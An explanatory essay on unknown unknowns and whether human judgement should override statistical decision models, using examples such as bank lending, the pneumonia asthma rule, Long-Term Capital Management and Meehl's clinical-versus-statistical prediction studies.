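# Unknown unknowns and the case for keeping human judgement in high-stakes decisions

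## What is an unknown unknown, and why might it call for human judgement?

An unknown unknown is something that affects the outcome of a decision without the decision-maker knowing that they have missed it. The term became common in American defence engineering as a name for technical problems that nobody had budgeted for, and people now use it whenever they argue about how far to trust calculation. One such argument is about whether a formula should replace a person in deciding whom to lend to, whom to release from prison, or which patient to treat first. A formula uses only the facts that its designers gave it. If something else matters, and especially if nobody realised that it mattered, the formula can go badly wrong. Many people conclude that a human being should make the final decision when the stakes are high. Others reply that human discretion usually adds more mistakes than it removes.

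For each past borrower, an imaginary bank has a record of income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments, and it knows whether the borrower repaid. Its analysts use these records to work out a rule that gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability of default. If the bank's limit is 10 per cent, it lends to an applicant whose probability is 4 per cent and refuses one whose probability is 15 per cent. A statistical model, also called a formula or an algorithm, is a fixed rule like this one, based on how past cases turned out, that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or decision. The recorded facts are its features, and what it predicts, here repayment or default, is the outcome. A loan officer overrides the model by refusing an applicant it would accept or accepting one it would refuse.

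The 4 per cent means that about four in every hundred past borrowers with records like this applicant's failed to repay. The features don't capture what set those four apart from the other ninety-six, and some of it may be obvious to anyone who talks to her.

The figure also depends on the future resembling the past. In *The Un-Modeled World*, the legal scholar Fagan (2022) takes two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant: the data must contain a regularity, and the context must stay much the same. Fagan imagines Ke Jie, a champion of the board game Go, changing the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Ke would then easily beat AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, until it had retrained on the new game. A distribution shift is a change in the world after which past cases no longer represent new ones. The bank might face one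 if the town's largest employer moved abroad. Nobody had recorded that employer's health as a feature, because it made no difference to who repaid while the employer was healthy.

### From weapons budgets to a press briefing

In *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Lighter (2011) reported what may be the earliest use of the phrase, in a sentence lamenting how much a professional field did not know. The sentence apparently came from a 1950 social work journal, but he could not confirm it. The earliest use he could confirm is from a 1969 Senate hearing on the defence budget, about the difficulty of setting a production price while engineering development, with its "unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", still lay ahead. By that year people in the trade had shortened the term to "unk-unk".

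A study that the Aerospace Industries Association sponsored in 1968 drew the same distinction. The official history by the OSD Historical Office, which serves the US Secretary of Defense, recounts the argument of one participant, Hudson Drake of the manufacturer North American Rockwell. Drake argued that a contractor can estimate with considerable precision the cost of technical problems he knows about and believes he can solve, but cannot estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns" at all. On the C-5A, a large Air Force transport aircraft, for example, brakes of ordinary carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, and the builders had to develop beryllium brakes. An error in one estimate tended to grow as later work built on it. Every project that the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development, after the contract for that work was in place.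 The contractors had an interest in this account, since the rival explanation for their overruns was bad management. But the official history reaches much the same conclusion, that repeated surprises of this kind made realistic target prices almost impossible to negotiate.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A journalist had told him of reports suggesting that there was no direct link between Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. His memoir, *Known and Unknown*, gives the fact that gravity makes objects fall as an example of a known known, the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme as a known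 unknown, and the hijackings of 11 September 2001 as an unknown unknown. His reply was weak as an answer about Iraq, because the possibility that something has escaped notice is not evidence for any particular thing.

Rumsfeld had heard a variant of the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both men sat on a commission on the ballistic missile threat. Its members worried about intelligence briefers who had no information about some activity and inferred that it had not happened. Rumsfeld writes that the briefers therefore misjudged other countries' missiles, some of which proved more advanced than anyone had thought. A bank can make the same mistake with a credit file that shows no missed payments, because the borrower may have missed payments that nobody reported.

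### Risk and uncertainty

Eighty years earlier, Knight (1921) had approached the problem from economics. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* proposed using "risk" for measurable uncertainty and keeping "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A champagne producer does not know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what proportion will, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Fire insurers do the same by pooling so many buildings that the total loss becomes predictable. Knight contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to invest heavily in extra capacity. The manufacturer can do some calculations, but he ends with an estimate, and there are too few similar decisions, if any, to work out how often such estimates fail. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique and no two buildings are quite alike.

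The bank's model treats lending as risk in this sense. It places each applicant in a group of past cases and uses the proportion that defaulted as its estimate. After a distribution shift, the estimate is as precise as before, but it is based on the wrong group.

People often confuse Knight's distinction with Rumsfeld's. Knight's manufacturer might be able to list everything that matters (demand, wages, the price of steel) and still not know the odds for any of it. All his unknowns would then be known unknowns, because an unknown unknown is something missing from the list. Knight allowed for these too, adding "for completeness" events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

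In Knight's account, people rely on judgement when they have no odds. He wrote that the capacity to form correct judgements is the main thing that makes a person useful in business, but he also thought the striking feature of this faculty was "its liability to error". In his view, people will act on a mere hunch as if it were certain, and how confident they feel has little to do with how good their judgement is. Later advocates of human discretion have tended to emphasise the value of judgement, while critics have tended to emphasise its errors.

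### Three kinds of missing factor

David Barnhart, to whom Lighter was replying, remarked that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. This matters here because "the model left something out" covers three different situations, and a person is more likely to be able to help in some than in others.

The simplest is private information, meaning facts available to the human decision-maker but not to the model. Suppose the bank's applicant mentions that her employer has told staff the plant will close in June. The form has no field for this, but the officer can easily see how it affects the prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl's well-known example of a broken leg is of this kind. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, argues that many so-called unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. He writes that investigators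 of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks commonly find that someone working on the project knew the crucial fact, but it never reached the people in charge. If so, Rumsfeld's prime example of an unknown unknown, a terrorist attack, is less clear-cut than it looks.

Most of Browning's remedies are ways to get people to pass on what they know, such as long interviews, channels for reporting bad news to superiors, and rewards for those who report it. They suggest that private information is a good reason to ask the loan officer what she has learned, but doesn't settle whether she should decide the case or only enter the new fact for the model to use.

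In a second situation, everyone agrees that a factor matters but nobody has measured it. The bank's analysts know that some borrowers have relatives who would help if they fell behind, and would use that information if they had it. An officer can form a rough impression of whether a borrower has such relatives. Insurers in Knight's day similarly set a rate for a class of buildings, then used judgement to adjust it for the special circumstances that, he noted, are practically always present. Knight thought one could tell with some accuracy whether a particular building was a better or worse risk than its class, and by how much, but he advised caution. That caution is reasonable because an officer's impression of a borrower's family may be based more on the borrower's accent than on the relatives themselves, and a bad enough estimate of a real factor does more harm than leaving it out.

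That leaves the unidentified factor, which nobody, including the modeller and the person on the spot, has yet recognised as relevant. Suppose a new service lets people borrow from twenty lenders in an afternoon, none of these loans appears in any credit file, and nobody has thought of this possibility. The loan officer cannot ask about it because she hasn't thought of it either. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and distinguish it from being unsure how likely something is. She can help only indirectly, if at all. She may feel uneasy about an application without being able to say why, or notice that recent defaults look odd and stop lending until someone has found out the reason.

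True unknown unknowns are the hardest case for people as well as for models, since human expectations also come from past experience. Fagan notes that people cannot perfectly predict the future, so a machine that copied their faculties would copy that limitation too. Readers of Browning's essay raised similar objections. One complained that his techniques find only what is knowable, and that a true unknown unknown stays hidden until something changes. Another warned that hindsight makes it easy to suppose that someone could have foreseen an event simply because it happened. Browning answered that his research had turned up many surprises that people could have caught by examining the right things earlier. That is a fair defence of his methods, but it concerns facts that somebody knew or could have looked up, not true unknown unknowns. He also advises managers to keep a general reserve besides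 the money they set aside for specific dangers. A reserve limits the damage from an unidentified factor, but it requires no insight into the individual case, so a fixed rule could provide for one as well as a person could.

Factors move from one category to another. Once somebody notices the new borrowing service, it is known but unmeasured, and once the bank adds a question about it to its form, it becomes a feature. So a person who notices such a factor may help improve a later model, even if they contribute nothing to the current decision.

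### The argument for human judgement, in four steps

The case for keeping a human being in charge, stated in full, runs as follows.

1. Every statistical model omits factors that affect the outcome.
2. Some of these omissions lead to disaster.
3. People sometimes detect what the model omits, or limit the damage.
4. What people save in this way exceeds what their own errors cost.

Few people would dispute that models omit things, or that an omission can be ruinous. But this alone is no reason to prefer a loan officer to a formula, because people leave things out too. Knight observed in 1921 that so many factors bear on an ordinary practical decision that nobody makes a real effort to take account of them all.

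It is also not enough to show that officers sometimes catch what the model missed. Suppose that in one year the bank's officers override the model 500 times, each time refusing a loan that it would have granted. In 20 of these cases they have found a real problem, and each refusal saves the bank £20,000. The other 480 applicants would have repaid, and each refusal costs the bank £1,000 in lost interest. The officers have saved £400,000 and lost £480,000. Every claim in the list except the last is true of this bank, yet it would have been £80,000 better off following the model. In general, if people make *c* correct overrides that save an average of *S*, and *w* wrong ones that cost an average of *L*, their overrides save money overall only when *c* × *S* is greater than *w* × *L*. If each correct override had saved £30,000, the officers would have saved the bank £120,000 overall.

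The officers can't easily work this out. They can describe the borrower whose plant closed, but the 480 people they turned away never got the chance to repay, so the bank has no record showing that refusing them was a mistake.

High stakes change the calculation, though not always in the same direction. A decision is high-stakes when the possible harm is large, when it is hard to reverse, or when it falls on someone who did not choose the risk. A loan that matters little to a bank with fifty thousand borrowers can be a disaster for a family that loses its house over it. The bank can rely on averages, but the family has only one case. Knight held that sensible people do not treat any case as isolated, but he made an exception for decisions on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. Where the harm is very great, *S* is large, and a few good catches can outweigh many needless interventions.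 But *L* may also be large. A doctor who overrides a sound recommendation to operate can lose the patient, just as one who follows a bad recommendation can, so the size of the stakes cannot by itself settle who should decide.

Knight held that, in general, anyone who wants to know how good a person's estimates are must record many of them and check how they turned out. This is feasible for judgements based on private information, because researchers can collect thousands of overrides and compare the results with what the model would have done. It is much harder for unidentified factors, because each one surprises everyone only once, and a person who claims to sense such dangers will have had very few chances to be right.

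## How does a missing factor make a model fail, and when is the failure disastrous?

A model can leave out an important factor and still predict well for years if one of the factors it does use rises and falls with the missing one. Its predictions go wrong when that link breaks. An example with round numbers shows how this happens and why the usual tests give no warning.

### The arithmetic of a missing factor

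Suppose that the size of loan a borrower can repay, *y*, depends on two things: her monthly income, *x*, and the monthly help she can get from relatives, *z*, which is negative if she is supporting them. With all three in hundreds of pounds, let the true relation be

*y* = 2*x* + 3*z*

A borrower has an income of £1,000 a month, and her relatives can spare £500. This gives *x* = 10 and *z* = 5, so she can repay 20 + 15 = 35, or £3,500. The bank records her income but knows nothing about her relatives.

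Among past borrowers, people with higher incomes tended to have richer families, and *z* averaged 0.5*x*. On average, a borrower with income *x* could therefore repay 2*x* + 3(0.5*x*) = 3.5*x*. An analyst who fits a straight line to the bank's records will get a slope of 3.5, although income contributes only 2. Statisticians call the extra 1.5 omitted-variable bias. It equals the missing factor's weight, 3, multiplied by that factor's average rise per unit of income, 0.5.

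The bias improves the predictions as long as families keep helping borrowers as they do now. A line with the "correct" slope of 2 would predict that borrowers earning £1,000 a month can repay £2,000, but on average they can repay £3,500. The line with a slope of 3.5 is wrong about individuals, since some have more generous relatives than others, but its errors cancel out at every level of income.

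Then a large pension fund collapses, and borrowers with good jobs find themselves supporting their parents. Suppose *z* now averages −0.5*x*, so the average borrower can repay 2*x* + 3(−0.5*x*) = 0.5*x*. At *x* = 10 the model still predicts 35, but the true average is now 5, so the bank lends £3,500 to people who can repay £500 on average. Income and family help each affect repayment as much as they did before, but the relationship between them has changed.

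More generally, if the missing factor has weight *c* and its average moves from *d* × *x* to *e* × *x*, the model's average error becomes *c* × (*d* − *e*) × *x*, which here is 3 × 1 × 10 = 30. Leaving out even a very important factor does no harm on average as long as the link holds, so *d* equals *e*. Once the link breaks, the error is largest where *x* is largest, which for this bank means its biggest loans.

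Analysts usually test a model by fitting it to some of the past cases and checking its predictions on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part set aside each time. The bank's model would pass, because all the cases come from years when *z* averaged 0.5*x*. A million more records from those years would only make the estimated slope of 3.5 more precise. Comparing new applicants with old ones might not help either, since their incomes could look the same. The bank would find out when loans started to fail. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, adds that cross-validation can be too optimistic when cases depend on one another in ways that the model ignores. For example, if two borrowers from one household fall on opposite sides of the split, the test case is hardly new.

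### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods produced rules that a person could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the rest. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner.

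Treatment is the missing factor here, as family help was in the loan example. The 46 features in one of the project's datasets covered medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care patients later received. In the past data, patients with asthma tended to receive intensive care, so a model without treatment as a feature attributed the benefit of that care to asthma.

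The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial in which predictions would help decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the asthma rule could have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive. By using the model, the hospital would itself have broken the link between the recorded factor and the missing one, whereas in the loan example an outside event broke it. The prediction was accurate only for patients who received the usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore considers a model with this pattern good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

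No patient came to harm, because people read the rule and saw that it made no medical sense. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. On one dataset, when comparing a randomly chosen patient who died with one who survived, a network gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could change that weight by hand.

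Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the original 1990s project. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns that nobody in the original project had recognised. Caruana's team suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

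Doctors knew asthma was dangerous and acted on that every day, so the danger was not an unidentified factor. But nobody had recorded its effect on treatment, and the modellers overlooked the danger until they saw the rule. The chest pain and lung disease patterns come closer to being unidentified factors, because people who had already found one such fault missed these two for about twenty years.

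This case is good but limited evidence for human judgement. Researchers with medical knowledge caught a serious error that high test scores had concealed, but they did so by examining a general rule before anyone used it. Overruling a model's advice about a particular patient is a different task, and nobody learned whether a busy doctor would have questioned a low risk score for one asthmatic patient. Even an expert would have to estimate how much to raise the asthma weight, because it would be unethical to withhold care from asthmatic patients to see how many died.

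The newer model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. If so, some of the model's accuracy came from doctors' unrecorded impressions, and the model would lose that accuracy in a hospital that began testing everyone.

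### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) did suffer a disaster. It opened in 1994 and looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. For example, it bought shares in Shell Transport and bet against shares in Royal Dutch, which were both claims on the income of the same oil group. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

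Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) returned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury and three financial regulators. The fund started 1998 with $4.8 billion of its own capital, and by the end of August it held more than $125 billion in assets. A fall of about 4 per cent in the value of those assets would wipe out $4.8 billion. On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to close widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August alone. On 23 September, fourteen firms that did business with it agreed to put in about $3.6 billion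 in return for 90 per cent of the fund, because they expected its collapse to cost them more.

The losses far exceeded what was likely according to conventional risk models, which had been fitted to calmer years. The models also relied on the assumptions that the fund's many positions would move largely independently and that it could sell them quickly, and both assumptions failed at the same time. The first assumption concerns correlation, which is 0 when two prices move independently and 1 when they move in step. Suppose a fund has twenty positions, each of which typically gains or loses $10 million in a month. If the correlation between every pair is 0.1, the whole fund typically gains or loses about $76 million. At 0.3 the figure is about $116 million, and if everything moves in step it is $200 million.

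LTCM worked with these figures too. The sociologist MacKenzie, who interviewed several of its partners, reports in *Arbitrage* that five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less, and that the firm used around 0.3 in its analyses to be safe. It also worked out what would happen in events too extreme for the statistics, such as a stock market crash or the failure of European monetary union, and bought what amounted to insurance against a default by the Italian government. One partner had helped to run the official inquiry into the 1987 crash. *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) argues that the fund underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and was concentrated. That may well be right about the numbers, but MacKenzie's interviews make it hard to believe that the partners took recent history at face value.

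MacKenzie's own explanation adds a factor that was missing from the price data. LTCM's success had led other firms to copy its trades, and when some of them sold, prices moved against all the others, who then had to sell too. LTCM knew that this overlap would make its positions move together to some extent, but it badly underestimated how far this could go. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, separates known risks that a firm measures wrongly from risks that it leaves out, and LTCM's failure seems to have been mainly of the first kind. Union Bank of Switzerland was a clearer case of leaving something out. It let a profitable group of traders stay outside its new risk system because including them would have meant changing their computers, and the group then lost a lot of money.

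Stulz also warns against inferring too much from one collapse. He imagines a fund with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 25 per cent in a year and a 1 per cent chance of losing 70 per cent, for an expected return of 24.05 per cent. If the chance of the loss is really 25 per cent, the expected return is only 1.25 per cent. A single 70 per cent loss could occur under either probability. A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of a large loss. From March 1994 to the end of 1997, LTCM had 37 months of gains and eight of losses, and its worst monthly loss was 2.9 per cent.

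Human beings were in charge of LTCM throughout, though people often cite it as a warning against trusting formulas. They chose the safety margins, which were too small. At the end of 1997 they returned $2.7 billion to investors without reducing the fund's positions, which left less capital to absorb a loss. Its lenders could have acted as a second check, but according to the President's Working Group they examined its risks very little, partly because the partners had impressive reputations.

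### A thousand decisions by one model

The President's Working Group suspected that some of those lenders had risk models that produced results similar to LTCM's. If so, the lenders' models gave little protection against errors in LTCM's. A model repeats its mistake in every case to which the mistake applies, and when many firms use one model, or several models fitted to the same years, they are all wrong at the same time. An applicant misjudged by one loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank uses the same model, she will get the same decision from each of them.

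Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year. If people make them, each decision has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, so there are 100 errors a year on average and nearly always between 70 and 130. If a model makes them, only 5 per cent are wrong in an ordinary year, but in one year out of a hundred a factor missing from the model changes and 60 per cent are wrong. The model averages 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 600 = 55.5 errors a year, which is little more than half the human average, but it makes 600 errors in the year when the missing factor changes.

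Whether the bad year matters more than the average depends on how the harm adds up. If each mistake does separate damage, the model is better, because it makes about 5,550 mistakes over a century and the people make 10,000. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a paper on why formulas so often beat experts, Recht (2025) argues that if everyone agrees to score decisions by their average and the future resembles the past, a statistical rule will win almost by definition. Scoring by the average is reasonable for many decisions, but it treats 600 errors in one year as no worse than six a year for a century.

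When errors do more damage in a single year than they would spread over several, the choice between the model and human judgement should depend on the worst year. A bank might survive 300 bad loans in a year but fail if it made 600. If failure does as much harm as *K* ordinary mistakes, on top of the mistakes themselves, the model's yearly average is equivalent to 55.5 + 0.01 × *K* mistakes, which exceeds the human figure of 100 once *K* is greater than 4,450. The model is therefore worse on average only if failure does more harm than about 45 years of ordinary human error. A bank's failure might or might not be that bad, but a nuclear war, which the false Soviet missile alarm of 1983 could have started, almost certainly would be.

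This calculation depends on the chance of a bad year, which nobody is likely to know. Ten good years are only weak evidence that the chance is low. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a bad year each year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first decade without one. If the chance were one in eleven, the model would be no better than people even on average, but it would still have about a 39 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a bad year.

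Defenders of formulas can fairly reply that human errors are not independent either. Loan officers learn from the same manuals, read the same news and copy colleagues who seem to be doing well. MacKenzie reports that traders at other firms were asked, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" Stulz asks why a firm would listen to a risk manager who wanted to prepare for a sharp fall in property prices when the property experts all thought one unlikely. If people in the example also have a year in a hundred when they get 60 per cent of cases wrong, their average rises to 105 errors and their worst year is as bad as the model's, so they have no advantage. Shared prejudice works differently. If most officers distrust the same accent, applicants who have it will suffer every year, even though there may never be a terrible year overall.

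Beunza and Stark (2009), in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, argue that markets built around models have a systemic risk of their own. Behavioural economists had instead blamed modern crises on human failings such as blind imitation and overconfidence. LTCM's fall involved both the risk from models and human failings, so it can't show which is worse.

Independent errors are a problem too, because they arise when different people, or the same person on different days, treat similar cases differently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, counts this inconsistency as an injustice in itself, though it adds that a consistent rule can still have no sensible basis. An organisation that keeps many human decision-makers to avoid a year of 600 errors accepts some unequal treatment every year.

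The total of 600 errors also depends on nobody intervening. If the organisation spots the fault after a month and hands the decisions back to people, the bad year has about 142 errors, 50 from the model and 92 from the people. Most of the danger therefore comes from the time it takes to notice the fault.

### How quickly accuracy goes

How long that takes depends partly on how suddenly the model fails. In the loan example, suppose the link between income and family help weakens gradually, so that the average of *z* falls by 0.1*x* each year. The error for a borrower on £1,000 a month then grows by £300 a year and takes ten years to reach £3,000. If a pension fund collapses overnight, the error can reach the same size at once. No single rate of decay fits all models, because the rate depends on what the modellers left out and how fast it changes. Google Flu Trends, for instance, estimated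 flu cases from web searches and kept overestimating them for a long time.

Testing a model on a later period is a better check than splitting one set of records. Caruana and colleagues did this with a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. Given one patient who returned and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who returned about 78 per cent of the time. This result gives some assurance that the patterns lasted into 2013, but none that they lasted into 2014.

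Finance has an example of a much faster change. Banks estimate a daily "value at risk", a loss they should exceed on only a small, stated proportion of days. Stulz reports that the Swiss bank UBS never exceeded its figure in 2006 and exceeded it 29 times in 2007. A limit meant to hold on 99% of days should be exceeded two or three times in a trading year, and one meant to hold on 95% of days about twelve times, so 29 is too many by either standard. The count also leaves out the size of the losses. Stulz points out that a bank's model could pass the standard statistical tests even if the bank lost $10 billion on one day in a hundred.

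This was partly because property prices had never before fallen while investors held large amounts of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Indices of the securities with the highest credit rating barely moved at first, so anyone estimating their risk from past prices would have thought them very safe before their value collapsed. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, attributes the failure of some firms' models to known unknowns, such as the difficulty of selling assets in a crisis, but blames the failures in 2008 mainly on unknown unknowns, including changes in regulation and market structure. The crisis was exceptional, though, so the UBS figures are a poor guide to how a credit or medical model performs over time in ordinary years.

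Retraining the model on recent cases cannot fix the problem quickly, because new outcomes take time to arrive. A bank that lends £3,500 to people who can repay £500 may not see the first missed payments for months, and it will keep making the same loans until then. If a hospital had adopted the asthma rule, retraining could have corrected it only after enough of the asthmatic patients the hospital sent home had died.

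## When does a person predict better than a formula?

The researchers who caught the asthma rule were examining a whole model before anyone used it, but arguments for human judgement more often concern a doctor, a loan officer or a parole board predicting how one case will turn out. Psychologists have compared such predictions with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have nearly always done at least as well. When people have done better, they have usually had information that the formula did not use.

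### Meehl's question

The modern debate began with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl considered two ways to get from facts about a person to a prediction. In clinical prediction, a specialist thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure always gives the same answer for the same facts. A mechanical procedure is also actuarial, or statistical, if it relies on how often each outcome occurred in past cases. The bank's model is actuarial, but an income limit for a tax credit is only mechanical because it isn't derived from past outcomes.

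These terms describe how someone combines the facts, not the kind of facts used. A nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into a formula, and a psychologist can interpret a page of test scores without one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics often confuse the kind of facts with the way they are combined. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break the terms of his parole. According to Recht, Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

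Many psychologists of the time doubted that past rates applied to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors by pointing out that if every patient were unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients either.

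Grove and Meehl reply that the odds matter even when a decision is made only once. They imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one live round in six chambers or a revolver with five. He should choose the first, even though he will pull the trigger only once. The odds also matter to a family that could lose its house over a single loan. But if the prisoner had seen where the live round was, he should act on that and ignore the odds. Meehl's opponents needed to show that clinicians often have this kind of knowledge.

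### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about men on parole from Illinois prisons, including their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man a point for every fact in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

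In Recht's account, two prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. The first was correct for 85 per cent of the men expected to succeed and 30 per cent of those expected to fail, and the second for 80 and 51 per cent. Burgess's score was correct for 86 and 51 per cent. Grove and Meehl write of three psychiatrists, who did slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists could leave doubtful cases undecided, which made their task easier, while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

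In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin tested whether extra information would help by comparing college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year students' grades from their school record and one aptitude test. The counsellors had the same information, plus further test results, a personality inventory, notes from an earlier interview and an eight-page form on which each student described their family, hobbies and reading. They also interviewed each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and somewhat worse for men. The counsellors probably did learn things that the equation left out, as an advocate of human judgement would expect, but this didn't make their predictions more accurate than the equation's.

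In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, Phyllis Wittman used a formula based on psychiatrists' impressions of their patients. She scored each patient on 30 points, some as subjective as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character, and weighted the points by how important earlier studies had made them seem. The formula was right about 90 per cent of the patients whose illness went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve. The psychiatrists' own forecasts were right about 52 and 49 per cent. The staff also judged the results of the treatment, which probably made their forecasts look better than they were. So the psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but a weighted sum of them predicted the results better than the psychiatrists did.

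By 1957 Meehl had found 27 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula did better in 17, the results were about equal in ten, and the clinician did better in none. Grove and several colleagues later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure, and published the full results in 2000. Grove and Meehl report that a study counted as a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula won 64, the clinician won eight, and 64 were roughly even. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference to how well they did against the formula.

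A 2006 analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht also discusses, reached a similar result. Of 48 predictions, the statistical method did better on 52 per cent, the two performed about equally on 38 per cent, and the clinician did better on 10 per cent. Neither analysis found that clinicians usually do much worse. In close to half of the 136 studies, a person did about as well as the formula, and Grove and Meehl argue for using the formula in those cases partly because it costs less.

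Critics often object that experts' own decisions distort comparisons between their predictions and a formula's. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) discuss a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's risk and the parole board almost always followed their recommendation. About a quarter of the prisoners released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated with failure above 0.06, while a formula using the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the most dangerous men, who then stayed in prison and had no chance to reoffend. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a different excuse for each study and offer no data for any of them. The objection deserves more weight than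 that, since it also arises in studies of judges who overrule bail algorithms. In Pennsylvania, though, the board released 85 per cent of the prisoners it decided on, and the interviewers' ratings barely predicted which of them would fail.

### Crude formulas and what they leave to people

In 1979, the psychologist Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a simple formula can beat experts even if nobody has worked out the best weight for each feature.

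Suppose a university is comparing two applicants. Ann scored 750 on the entrance test and has an average grade of 3.3, while Ben scored 680 and has an average of 3.7. Test scores and grades are on different scales, so the university subtracts the average for all applicants from each figure and divides by the usual spread. If test scores average 650 with a spread of 100, Ann gets 1.0 and Ben gets 0.3. If grades average 3.5 with a spread of 0.25, Ann gets −0.8 and Ben gets 0.8. With equal weights, Ann's total is 0.2 and Ben's is 1.1, so Ben ranks higher. The university only had to decide which facts to use and that higher is better for both, so it needed no data on past outcomes.

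Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan compared such formulas with people's predictions. They also tried formulas in which a person chose whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, and a computer chose the size of its weight at random. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, so higher is better. The last column shows results for formulas whose weights came from past cases, tested on other cases.

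| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

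Even random weights did better on average than the judges. The human figure in the last row is imprecise because it comes from only 23 students, but the pattern is the same in every row. Of the 29 psychologists who assessed the psychiatric patients, only five did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula.

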